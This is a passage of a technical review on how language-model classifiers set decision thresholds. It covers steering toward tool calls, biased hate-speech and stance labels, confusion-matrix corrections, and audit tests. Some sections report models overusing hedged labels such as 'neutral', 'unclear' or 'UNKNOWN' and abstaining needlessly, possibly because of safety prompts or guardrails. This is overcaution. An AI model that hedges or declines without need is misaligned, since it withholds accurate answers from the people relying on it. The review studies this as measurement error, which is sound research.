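Dong and colleagues also moved the threshold by steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. They derived the vector from activations that predicted whether the model would answer "Yes" or "No" on FlipAct, then tested it on When2Call, a benchmark in which the model can call a tool, ask for missing details, answer directly or say that it can't help.

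| Model | Share of tool calls | c | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b | 24% → 29% | 0.78 → 0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B (older release) | 37% → 55% | 0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% → 50% | 0.10 → 0.01 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 60% | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 |
| phi-4 | 57% → 59% | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 |

Steering made all five models more likely to act, but none became much more accurate. Qwen3-8B and phi-4 already called tools too readily, so they needed a shift in the opposite direction. Two of the shifts are doubtful. Random vectors of the same size shifted Qwen3.5-27B about as much as the steering vector did, and phi-4's shift disappeared when the researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the examples and measured the effect on the other.

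Across five benchmarks, a fixed push towards acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark and clearly raised it in two. When Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push, five combinations improved and one got worse. Adding a constant to the score of one answer is a much simpler way to move a threshold, and it worked about as well wherever the software could read that score.

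The researchers also trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, which made the shift permanent. Accuracy on new FlipAct questions rose by one to five percentage points, but tests with reversed questions showed that most of the shift was a new preference for "Yes". In Qwen3-8B, training raised the share of answers in favour of acting by 30 points under the usual wording and lowered it by 11 points under the reversed wordings. Half the sum of these changes, about 9 points, is a greater readiness to act, and half the difference, about 20 points, is the preference for "Yes".

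### The same model on other tasks

If caution were a general trait of a model, the model's threshold on FlipAct should predict its criterion on other tasks. Dong and colleagues tested this for 18 models on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Decision | Correlation of thresholds | Correlation of discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call | Whether to call a tool | −0.01 | 0.67 |
| QuestBench | Whether a problem gives enough information to solve it | −0.02 | 0.69 |
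| When2Tool | Whether a task needs a tool | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| BFCL | Whether a listed function fits the request | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Discriminability carried over to three of the four benchmarks, but the threshold carried over only to BFCL. Even there, the correlation drops to 0.21 without the three models with the lowest thresholds. The sample is small and most of the thresholds are similar, so a weak general tendency could have gone unnoticed.

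The criterion c can change sign within one model. The older Mistral Small release had a c of 1.38 on QuestBench and −1.44 on When2Tool. Acting meant answering "Yes" on both benchmarks, so a preference for one word cannot explain the difference.

Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B were very cautious on FlipAct, where they favoured "No", but they called tools too readily on When2Call, where the answers were letters. A preference for "No" may also explain part of this contrast. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, also found that these two models and four others called tools too often on When2Call.

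The available options also affect c. On When2Call, JEV's c was −1.15 when it judged whether a tool call was right, and 0.02 when it could choose between calling the tool, asking a question and declining.

Calling a model "conservative" therefore makes little sense without naming the task, the answer options and the gold labels. The clinical-trial results from Li and colleagues fit this view. Mistral Small 3.1's criterion ranged from −0.05 to 1.14 across the domains of a single rating tool. This version falls between the two releases that had opposite thresholds on FlipAct.

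### Reversal with three labels

A three-label version of the reversal could ask whether a trial's investigators generated the allocation sequence adequately and, separately, whether they generated it inadequately. Both questions would allow "yes", "no" and "unclear". A "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second would both mean low risk, while "unclear" would have the same meaning in both questions.

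The criterion c can then replace τ. Suppose c takes the values from the earlier invented example, with 0.74 (prompt B) under the usual question and 0 (prompt A) under the reversed one. The threshold on the evidence is (0.74 + 0)/2 = 0.37, and the preference for "no" is (0.74 − 0)/2 = 0.37, so half of the apparent caution would come from the preference for "no".

This method cannot detect a preference for "unclear". A model that overuses the label does so under both wordings, which looks the same as a strict threshold. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, which used a task with the labels TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered UNKNOWN on 73% of the items with a definite answer. Answering UNKNOWN to both a statement and its negation is consistent, so a consistency check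 does not flag it.

Their procedure first asks the model to reconsider. If both answers are UNKNOWN, it removes that option and asks whether the premises prove the statement and whether they prove its negation. A "yes" to only one of these questions determines the label, and any other combination leaves it UNKNOWN. The whole procedure reduced the share of needless UNKNOWNs from 73% to 53% and raised accuracy from 42% to 49%. However, it also increased the number of undecidable items given a definite label from 13 to 21 out of 69. A strong preference for "No" would also make the last step ineffective, because "no" to both questions leaves the item UNKNOWN.

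The reversed question needs careful wording too. "Is the risk low?" and "Is the risk high?" are not exact opposites, since the correct answer to both is "no" for a trial at moderate risk. Adding "not" to a question can make replies contradict themselves. Huang, Lu and Cai found that the opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the reply 31% of the time after questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", compared with 3% after plain questions.

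Models may also answer poorly when a question is replaced by its exact opposite. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked models "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" and found that their replies separated right from wrong with an AUC of only 0.665. A measure from the models' internal activations reached 0.802, so the models still had much of the information but expressed it poorly. If d′ falls sharply under the reversed wording, half the sum and half the difference no longer cleanly separate the threshold from the word preference.

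Reversal can also miss a preference that appears in another answer format. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) found that GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no preference on reversed yes-or-no questions (−0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1), but favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42 when neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no". Huang also let models state their decisions in free text, which avoids fixed answer words, and had two other models label the replies. The two labelling models agreed on 99.3% of replies and disagreed only about whether a reply had committed to a decision.

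## Hate speech and political stance labels

Social scientists often use classifiers to estimate how common something is, such as the share of posts that oppose a policy. A single wrong label hardly affects the estimate, but errors that mostly run in one direction can badly distort it. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for such errors in Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Four prompts per task gave 72 combinations of model, task and prompt.

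### Opposite errors on the same tweets

The table gives the error rates under the plainest prompt and the d′ and c calculated from them. The permissive labels ("non-hate" and "non-offensive") count as positive, so a higher c means more flagging.

| Task and model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 1.19 | −0.12 |
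| Hate speech, Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| Hate speech, Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| Offensive language, Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 1.26 | −1.24 |
| Offensive language, Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 1.46 | −0.24 |
| Offensive language, Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 1.55 | −0.14 |

Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the rest. Mistral made the opposite error on hate speech, flagging 60.4% of the tweets that contained none. The models differ much more in their thresholds (c from −1.24 to 0.95) than in how well they tell the tweets apart (d′ from 1.19 to 1.55).

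Kotte calls Zephyr's pattern "leniency bias" and the pattern in Mistral and Qwen "overcorrection". Each name fits only one of the two tasks, because Zephyr's threshold for hate speech was close to neutral, and Mistral and Qwen were slightly permissive on offensive language. In all three models, c was about one unit lower for offensive language than for hate speech. This similarity suggests that the people who labelled the two datasets applied different standards. Kotte's prompts named the labels without defining them, so the models were not told what those standards were.

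### Abortion stance under four prompts

The 280 tweets about abortion could be labeled "against", "favor" or "none", with "none" acting as the hedged label. The gold label was "against" for 67.5% of them. Under the plain prompt, Zephyr labeled 27.9% "against" and the other two models labeled 43.9% "against", so the models understated opposition by 24 to 40 percentage points. Zephyr must have missed at least 59% of the tweets with an "against" gold label, and the others at least 35%.

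Kotte reports that the models moved these tweets towards "none". The prompt didn't specify whether "none" meant that the author had no stance or that the tweet didn't state one. A model applying the second meaning would choose "none" for a tweet that only implied opposition.

The plain prompt, which Kotte calls "neutral", asked only for one label. A safety prompt described the model as a responsible assistant committed to fairness and avoiding harm. A depersonalised prompt described the model as "a deterministic text-classification function", and a chain-of-thought prompt asked for brief reasoning before the label. The table shows the share of tweets that received each label.

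| Label and model | Plain | Safety | Depersonalised | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (gold 43.0%), Zephyr | 43.0% | 40.4% | 36.6% | 47.0% |
| Hate speech, Mistral | 75.2% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 65.0% |
| Hate speech, Qwen | 70.6% | 68.6% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| Against abortion (gold 67.5%), Zephyr | 27.9% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| Against abortion, Mistral | 43.9% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 53.9% |
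| Against abortion, Qwen | 43.9% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 40.7% |

No alternative prompt improved the estimates for every model. The safety prompt made the stance estimates worse for Zephyr and Mistral and slightly better for Qwen. It also lowered the share of hate-speech labels in all three models, although similar wording makes chatbots refuse more requests. A model told to avoid harm may become less likely to label a text as hate speech because the label is an accusation against the writer.

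The depersonalised prompt worsened Mistral's stance estimate, improved Qwen's and barely changed Zephyr's. Chain of thought raised Mistral's estimate of opposition by 10 points, the largest improvement on this task, but lowered Qwen's by 3.2. All 12 estimates of opposition were still at least 13.6 points too low. Kotte warns that these error rates may not carry over to larger models.

A classifier's estimate of a category's share can also get worse when its individual labels become more accurate. Under the plain prompt, Zephyr's estimate of hate speech matched the gold share exactly, because it missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 others. Chain of thought cut the share of hateful tweets it missed from 31.6% to 20.2%. The published figures imply that its rate of wrong flags also fell slightly, to about 22%. But the two kinds of error no longer cancelled out, so its estimate rose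 above the gold share, to 47.0%.

### A neutral label and the estimated share

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 posts oppose a policy, 200 support it and 200 are neutral. A one-way classifier makes mistakes only by labeling posts as neutral, which it does to 150 opposed posts and 10 supportive ones. A balanced classifier also makes 160 mistakes. It labels 40 opposed posts as supportive and another 40 as neutral, and it labels 40 supportive posts and 40 neutral posts as opposed.

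| | Gold labels | One-way classifier | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 600 | 450 | 600 |
| Supportive | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| Neutral | 200 | 360 | 200 |
| Accuracy | | 84% | 84% |

Both classifiers are 84% accurate. The balanced one estimates every share exactly right, while the one-way classifier estimates a 60% majority as a 45% minority and nearly doubles the neutral share. Accuracy doesn't measure the direction of mistakes, which affects estimates of shares.

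The one-way classifier also shrinks differences between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another opposed the policy, it would report 45% and 30%, reducing the gap from 20 points to 15.

Balanced errors can also distort estimates of how common hate speech is, because they cancel only when hate speech makes up a particular share of the posts. With Zephyr's error rates under the plain prompt, a collection with 20% hate speech would appear to contain 33%, and one with 40% would appear to contain 42%. A researcher tracking hate speech over time would measure that doubling as a rise of about nine percentage points.

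Hedged labels can also inflate a category's estimated share if researchers count them as positives. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) estimated how many of 2,977 UK police logs contained signs of each of four kinds of vulnerability. The raw estimates were too high for all four, mainly because many of the model's "uncertain" classifications were mistaken.

### Correction with the inverse confusion matrix

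If researchers know how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from its labels to the true shares. Let π be the list of true shares and q the list of shares the classifier reports. Let M be the confusion matrix, in which the entry in row j and column k is the probability that an item whose true class is k gets label j. Then

q = Mπ, so π = M⁻¹q

Researchers estimate M from a sample with gold labels and apply its inverse to the much larger set without them. For the one-way classifier, with the classes in the order opposed, supportive and neutral:

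| Label given | True class: opposed | True class: supportive | True class: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Supportive | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 |

The zeros make this matrix easy to invert by hand. The opposed share is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60 and the supportive share is 0.19/0.95 = 0.20. The neutral share is 0.36 − 0.25 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.20. The correction recovers all three shares without changing any post's label.

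With two labels, the calculation reduces to a formula that *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses to correct for a classifier's errors:

true share = (reported share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

TPR and FPR are the hit and false-alarm rates, with the flagged label counted as positive. For Mistral on hate speech, this gives (0.752 − 0.604)/(0.949 − 0.604) = 0.43, which matches the gold share. The match is guaranteed here because the error rates come from the same tweets.

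The correction works on new data only if the error rates stay the same. Suppose opposed posts become more sarcastic the following month, and the one-way classifier labels 40% of them neutral instead of 25%. Opinion hasn't changed, but the classifier now labels 36% of posts opposed. Correcting this with the old matrix gives 0.36/0.75 = 48%, so the researcher would wrongly report a 12-point fall in opposition. A new prompt or a change in a hosted model can cause the same problem, as can a gold sample that doesn't resemble the target data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a convenience sample gives the wrong correction if errors are more common on risky or widely viewed posts.

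The correction also magnifies small errors. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, which is only 0.345 for Mistral, so each percentage point of error in the reported share becomes about three points in the corrected one. If Mistral flagged 70% of a new set of tweets, the corrected share would be 28% with the original FPR of 0.604 but 38% with an FPR of 0.55.

Gold samples are often too small for a precise correction. Kotte recommends checking 50 to 100 labelled items before a large project, which is enough to reveal a bias of 24 points. But if a researcher estimated the one-way classifier's rate of 0.75 from 50 opposed posts, the 95% interval for the corrected share would run from about 52% to 71%. *AuAu* accounts for this uncertainty by resampling the gold labels along with the model's answers.

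In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a correction reduced an estimated difference between two conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The corrected figure was hardly any closer to the reference estimate of 7.0, and its interval included zero. The method fails completely if the classifier never uses a label because, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out, no reweighting can recover cases from a classifier that flagged none.

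Oded (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, used an inverse confusion matrix to correct group averages instead of shares. The study labelled 2.7 million Reddit comments about the Israel–Gaza war as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. On a gold sample, the classifier labelled 12.9% of the pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian and 6.5% of the pro-Palestinian comments as pro-Israel. Mixing the groups this way makes them look more alike, and correcting for it widened the gap in average toxicity scores from 0.041 to 0.053.

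Oded treats these two figures as lower and upper bounds on the true gap. These bounds are valid only if the classifier's mistakes don't depend on toxicity, and Oded admits that they may. The correction also covers only the two partisan labels. The classifier labeled 69% of the comments undefined, and because the matrix omits that label, we can't use it to tell whether some of those comments belonged to either side.

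A model can raise its average score over all three labels by labeling ambiguous comments "undefined". Oded took the useful precaution of also scoring the models on the two partisan labels alone, and chose one that did slightly worse overall but better on those two.

### Guardrails and neutral labels

Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, suggest that models use neutral labels too often because of their guardrails (the training and system prompts meant to prevent offensive answers). An earlier study by Rogers and a colleague gave models openings that invite stereotypes, such as "why are older men", and recorded how often they refused to continue. Llama 2 refused most often, followed by Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B.

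Rogers and Zhang then had these four models label posts about the Russia–Ukraine war from Weibo, a Chinese social network, as pro-Russian, pro-Ukraine or neutral. All four called most posts neutral, while experts had found most of them pro-Russian. The models that refused more often also chose neutral more often, but Rogers and Zhang describe the differences as small.

This design doesn't support a causal conclusion. Four models would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24, and Rogers and Zhang don't test whether the differences in neutral labels exceed chance. The models also come from different developers and differ in their training data and perhaps in how well they handle Chinese slang, any of which could produce the same ranking. The small differences in neutral labels are also evidence against a strong effect, since Falcon was far less guarded than Llama but labelled nearly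 as many posts neutral.

The prompt may explain why all four models leaned towards neutral. It defined neutral posts as those giving factual updates "without assigning blame", and its examples of pro-Russian posts were slang insults for Ukrainian soldiers. By that standard, a report that Hungary refuses to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy looks neutral. The experts labelled it pro-Russian, apparently because they saw it as part of a wider narrative about Western hostility to Russia.

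Another weakness is that the gold labels aren't independent judgments, because the experts made them by correcting labels from GPT-3.5. A low share of neutral labels doesn't make a model more accurate. Falcon, for example, labelled two of five sample posts pro-Ukraine when the experts considered all five pro-Russian.

A proper test of the guardrail explanation would compare versions of one model with and without safety training, using the same prompt and posts. Kotte's safety prompt comes closer to this than the comparison of four models, because it changes the instructions but not the model. It reduced "against" labels in two models and increased them in the third. This is weak and inconsistent support, although a prompt may have much less effect than training.

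### Prompt style and prompt content

Some older evidence suggests that a small change to a prompt can greatly increase the share of neutral labels. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, had GPT-3.5 rate the sentiment of 2,210 film reviews on a five-point scale. When the prompts also asked for an explanation, the share of neutral labels rose from 19.7% to 54.4%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 36%. Only 17.6% of the reviews were neutral according to the gold labels.

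Newer models seem less sensitive to style. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) used three codebooks, the written instructions researchers give human annotators, as prompts. One codebook covered promises in chat messages from an economics experiment, and two covered levels of strategic reasoning. With the full codebook and its examples, GPT 5.4 agreed with the human labels on 82% to 88% of the messages, depending on the task. The three other models agreed on 68% to 87%.

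When the prompt included the full codebook text, formatting changes such as replacing bullet lists with prose significantly affected accuracy in only two of 48 comparisons. The prompt's content mattered much more. On one reasoning task, GPT 5.4's accuracy was 81.3% with the full instructions and 47.4% with a one-line version. Adding the codebook's examples raised its accuracy on promises by 14 points.

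This is good evidence that researchers can worry less about formatting if they use a strong model and a detailed codebook. It is weaker evidence about hedging, because none of the tasks had a hedged label and Çelebi and Penczynski tested only messages on which both annotators had agreed, which removed many of the ambiguous cases. They also measured accuracy, which can stay the same while the share of messages given each label changes. They describe their material as a best-case setting.

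Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how often better prompts fix a model's mistakes. Nine models first labelled texts for toxicity or similar categories, given only the category's name. The researchers then added definitions, examples or automatic prompt optimisation, which fixed only 34.8% of the initial errors. The rate was 52% for errors made with moderate confidence and 21% for those made with confidence above 90%.

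This figure doesn't count the correct answers that the prompts made wrong. The dataset's own definition changed 11.3% of the labels but raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Since there were only two possible labels, it must have corrected about 6.5% of the labels and made about 4.8% wrong.

Changing the definition also moved the threshold. Casanova and colleagues swapped in definitions from other datasets. Narrow definitions that required an attack on a protected group lowered the share of positive labels by 7 to 12 percentage points, while the two broadest definitions raised it by 9 to 13 points. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it could not be used to detect that a definition was wrong for the task.

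These findings help explain why Kotte's four prompts moved the estimates so little. The prompts changed the model's role or procedure but did not define hate speech or opposition. A definition might have moved the estimates much further, though not necessarily in the right direction.

### False conclusions from labelled text

Researchers often use labels to test hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more economic arguments than another's. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM labels lead to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

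The strongest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small ones for about half. Missed effects were more common than false discoveries. An overused neutral label would produce missed effects by shrinking the differences between groups, but Baumann and colleagues didn't isolate this cause. Error rates were highest, near 70%, for results close to the threshold for statistical significance.

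Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in these errors, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for the model's performance. Yet by choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, a dishonest researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, hide 98.1% of true effects, and reverse the direction of 68.3%. Both results can hold because prompts can have a small effect on average while a researcher picks the most misleading of many combinations of model and prompt. Choosing prompts alone would probably give a dishonest researcher fewer ways to mislead.

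Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no LLM labels kept false positives at around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for methods that mixed human and LLM labels without a correction. Even 1,000 human labels led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, because a small sample misses many real effects.

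## Tests that separate caution from miscalibration

An audit of a classifier that hedges too often can begin with cheap checks on labels it has already produced, then move on to tests that need new runs or human readers. An invented example runs through the steps below. A model rates 200 trials for sequence generation under two prompts that differ in one sentence. Prompt A tells the model to answer "unclear" when in doubt, and prompt B leaves that sentence out. (The numbers are new and have nothing to do with the earlier two-label example.)

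### The full table of labels

The first step is to count every combination of gold label and model label.

| Gold label | A: low | A: unclear | A: high | B: low | B: unclear | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (120) | 70 | 48 | 2 | 100 | 19 | 1 |
| Unclear (50) | 5 | 43 | 2 | 18 | 30 | 2 |
| High (30) | 1 | 14 | 15 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| All 200 | 76 | 105 | 19 | 122 | 58 | 20 |

Accuracy rises from 64% under prompt A to 73.5% under prompt B, and kappa from 0.43 to 0.52, but neither score distinguishes between types of error. In the table, 48 of prompt A's 72 errors are trials that the reviewers rated low and the model rated unclear, while only five are trials that the reviewers rated unclear and the model rated low. Under prompt B, these counts are nearly equal, at 19 and 18.

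We can't tell from the table why the 48 trials fell in that cell, because a strict prompt, a sentence lost during PDF conversion, and a lenient reviewer would each put a trial there.

### Comparing label shares

A test of marginal homogeneity checks whether the model uses each label as often as the reviewers did. The usual one for three or more labels is the Stuart–Maxwell test. Sun and Yang (2008), in *Generalized McNemar's Test for Homogeneity of the Marginal Distributions*, give a formula for three labels that needs only a calculator. Number the labels 1 to 3, and let nᵢⱼ be the number of items with gold label i and model label j. Let dᵢ be the gold total for label i minus the model's total, and let mᵢⱼ be the average of nᵢⱼ and nⱼᵢ. Then

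χ² = (m₂₃d₁² + m₁₃d₂² + m₁₂d₃²) / [2(m₁₂m₂₃ + m₁₂m₁₃ + m₁₃m₂₃)]

For prompt A, the differences are 44, −55 and 11, and the averages are m₁₂ = 26.5, m₁₃ = 1.5 and m₂₃ = 8. This gives χ² = 23,232/527.5 = 44.0, which is far too large to be due to chance. Prompt B gives χ² = 6.28 with two degrees of freedom, so p = 0.043.

Prompt B's result is a little surprising, since its totals for "low" are almost identical (122 against 120). McNemar's test, the two-label version, shows which label differs. For each label, it compares b, the number of items that only the reviewers gave that label, with c, the number that only the model did, using (b − c)²/(b + c). The counts are 20 and 22 for "low", 20 and 28 for "unclear", and 13 and 3 for "high". Only the counts for "high" differ significantly (χ² = 6.25, p = 0.012). The model underuses "high" under both prompts, and removing the fallback instruction did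 not correct this. *Neurosurgical literature classification* describes the same sequence of an overall test followed by one test per label for comparing automated classification of papers with human labels.

The Stuart–Maxwell test treats the labels as unordered, according to *Extending the Stuart-Maxwell Test to Account for Ordinal Category Levels* (2021). Sun and Yang note that tests designed for ordered labels can be much more powerful. But ignoring the order may be better when "unclear" means the report omits the method, because that label doesn't lie between low and high. The R function documented by Signorell in *Stuart-Maxwell Marginal Homogeneity Test* calculates the statistic, although the page describes a stricter hypothesis, that the two cells in every mirrored pair have equal probabilities.

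A classifier can pass the test and still be inaccurate, because its errors can cancel out. Zephyr's estimate of the share of hate speech exactly matched the gold share even though it made 68 errors in each direction. A classifier can also fail the test without having too strict a threshold. If 90% of trials deserve "low", a model with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion will label only about 72% of all trials "low". A base-rate correction would then help more than a new prompt.

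McNemar's test can also compare two prompts directly, if the auditor keeps each item's label under both. MedCalc's *McNemar test* gives an example in which 15 patients tested positive on one blood clot test and negative on the other, while four had the reverse result (p = 0.019). According to the page, the difference could reflect greater sensitivity, lower specificity or a different threshold, and statistics alone can't show which.

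### The same items with one sentence changed

An auditor can test whether a sentence in the prompt causes the hedging by running the same model on the same items with and without that sentence. None of the clinical-trial studies did this with a fallback instruction, and the fallback prompts in the refusal experiment changed too many other things to isolate the instruction's effect.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this test to a closely related problem. The models receive a list and a question about something that isn't on it, such as whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The right label is "certified negative" if the list is complete and covers the whole question, and "unknown" if it is partial or complete only for one track of the conference. The main test set has 2,500 pairs of items that differ only in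 the description of the list's coverage.

One prompt stated this rule, and another also made "unknown" the default. The table shows the effect of adding that default. "Certified negative" counts as positive because it is the definite label.

| Model | Wrongly certified | Wrongly left unknown | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9% → 13.0% | 13.2% → 30.6% | 1.73 → 1.63 | −0.25 → 0.31 |
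| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.3% → 12.1% | 19.6% → 21.7% | 1.97 → 1.95 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.6% → 31.0% | 5.4% → 6.8% | 1.74 → 1.99 | −0.74 → −0.50 |

In Qwen, the default halved one type of error, more than doubled the other, and slightly lowered d′, as critics of fallback instructions suspect. It had little effect on Haiku. Gemma's threshold for certifying was far too low without the default, which moved the threshold and also improved discriminability. Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.1%. A fallback instruction can therefore be harmful, irrelevant or useful depending on the model, so an auditor has to test it on the model in use.

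A prompt may also state the same rule more than once, as the GEPA prompt for sequence generation does. Versions that each omit one statement of the rule are worth running, as is a version that omits them all. The original prompt needs to be rerun at the same time, in case the hosted model has changed. Reversing the question will show how much of the caution is a preference for answering "no".

### d′ and c for the two prompts

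In the invented example, prompt A clears 70 of the 120 deserving trials and 6 of the 80 others, so H = 0.583 and FA = 0.075. Prompt B clears 100 of the deserving trials and 22 of the others, so H = 0.833 and FA = 0.275.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| z(H) | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| z(FA) | −1.44 | −0.60 |
| d′ | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| c | 0.61 | −0.18 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 73.5% |

Accuracy rose by 9.5 points while d′ fell slightly, so the gain comes from the threshold and not from the model getting better at telling sound trials from doubtful ones. The model cleared more of both, which raised accuracy because most trials in this set are sound.

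The evidence that c changed is stronger than the evidence that d′ stayed the same. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the change in c (about 0.8) has a standard error of about 0.16, so it is very unlikely to be noise. The change in d′ (−0.08) has a standard error of about 0.31, so d′ could have risen or fallen by half a unit. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take nearly 2,000 trials, or fewer if the two prompts' answers are strongly correlated.

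### Sweeping the threshold

If the software gives access to the label probabilities, the auditor can move the threshold without changing the prompt. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) describes the procedure for medical images. The procedure rescales the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" to add up to 1, then varies the threshold. Choosing the more likely word is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. For three labels, the score could be the probability of "low" divided by the total for all three.

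Each cut-off gives one pair of H and FA, and the pairs trace the curve of what the model could achieve under that prompt. If prompt B's result lies on prompt A's curve, prompt B only moved the threshold. The invented example has no label probabilities, but the curve can be predicted from the two-normal model as H = Φ[z(FA) + d′]. At prompt B's false-alarm rate, prompt A should reach a hit rate of Φ(−0.60 + 1.65) = 0.85, or 102 trials cleared. Prompt B cleared 100, so a looser cut-off under prompt A would have done just as well.

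A sweep can also show movement that labels hide, as in the saturated answers that Laubrock found.

Label probabilities also have problems. Some services reveal only the 20 most likely tokens. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values they express, assigns a probability of 1 to the chosen label when the other label is not among those tokens. Many items may then tie at the extreme, where a sweep of cut-offs can't separate them. A model may also favour the letter A over B whatever the two letters stand for. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) found this effect large enough to randomise which letter meant "true" in all its experiments. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that label probabilities depend on the format of the prompt, so a cut-off chosen under one prompt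 may not suit another.

### Blind adjudication

The steps so far assume that the gold labels are correct. To check them, people who know the rating criteria need to re-rate a sample of trials without seeing the gold label, the model's label or the model's reasoning. The sample should include trials on which the model and the reviewers agreed.

To test whether the model's hedges identified lenient gold labels, blind adjudicators need to read the trials on which the model and reviewers agreed as well as the disputed ones. In the invented example, the model under prompt A rated 48 of the reviewers' "low" trials unclear and agreed with the reviewers on 70. Suppose the adjudicators rate 24 of the 48 disputed trials unclear. If they also rate 35 of the 70 agreed trials unclear, they are simply stricter than the reviewers, and the model's hedges were no better than chance at finding the trials they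 object to. If they rate only seven of the 70 unclear, the model did find trials whose labels were more likely to be lenient. Against the corrected labels, the model's d′ would be 0.73 in the first case and 1.74 in the second.

The adjudications by Li and colleagues and in the PFAS study covered only disputed ratings, and neither was blind. Gandhi and colleagues' masked panel rated every trial, so it comes closer to separating caution from miscalibration.

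Errors in gold labels can fall mostly in one direction. Cacioli's software marked answers to factual questions right or wrong by matching them against a list of accepted answers. When a person checked 1,200 of these marks, the rate of false matches was 1.3%, but the rate of missed matches (right answers marked wrong) was 30.1%. Checking only the answers marked right would have missed nearly all of these errors. Cacioli argues that the missed matches don't affect his comparisons between temperatures because each question gets the same wordy answer at every temperature. That is hard to reconcile with his main finding that temperature changes the answers.

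Adjudicators have thresholds too. If they often disagree, their majority vote is another noisy gold label, and the audit should report how often they disagreed before discussion.

### Editing the document

The most direct test of a hedge is to change the evidence. If a model rates a trial "unclear" because the report doesn't say how the investigators generated the sequence, the auditor can add the missing detail, such as "using a computer-generated list of random numbers", and the label should change to "low". If it stays "unclear", the hedge doesn't depend on that evidence. The auditor can also delete the sentence describing sequence generation from a report the model rated "low", and the label should change to "unclear".

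Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, made edits of this kind to 130 pages about medicines. The models had to choose which of five diseases a drug treats (or must not be used for), or answer "Not enough information to tell". Each original page named the right disease. One edit replaced the name with a broader category, such as "hyperlipidemia" for "familial hyperlipidemia", and another deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. On average, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained on about 19% of the original pages, 31% of the vaguer ones and 48% of those with the sentences deleted.

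These models' hedges depend only partly on the evidence. After the deletion, the models still picked a disease more than half of the time. They also abstained on about a fifth of the pages that named the answer. Missing words can't explain most of those abstentions, though a page may mention a disease without stating its connection to the drug.

Rayeed and colleagues also tested a sentence telling the models to abstain when the page names only the disease's broad category. On a larger set of questions, this instruction raised abstention by 15.2 percentage points on such pages, but also by 14.0 points on pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its category, and by 9.1 points on pages that named the disease. Although the instruction was specific, its effect was largely a general increase in abstention.

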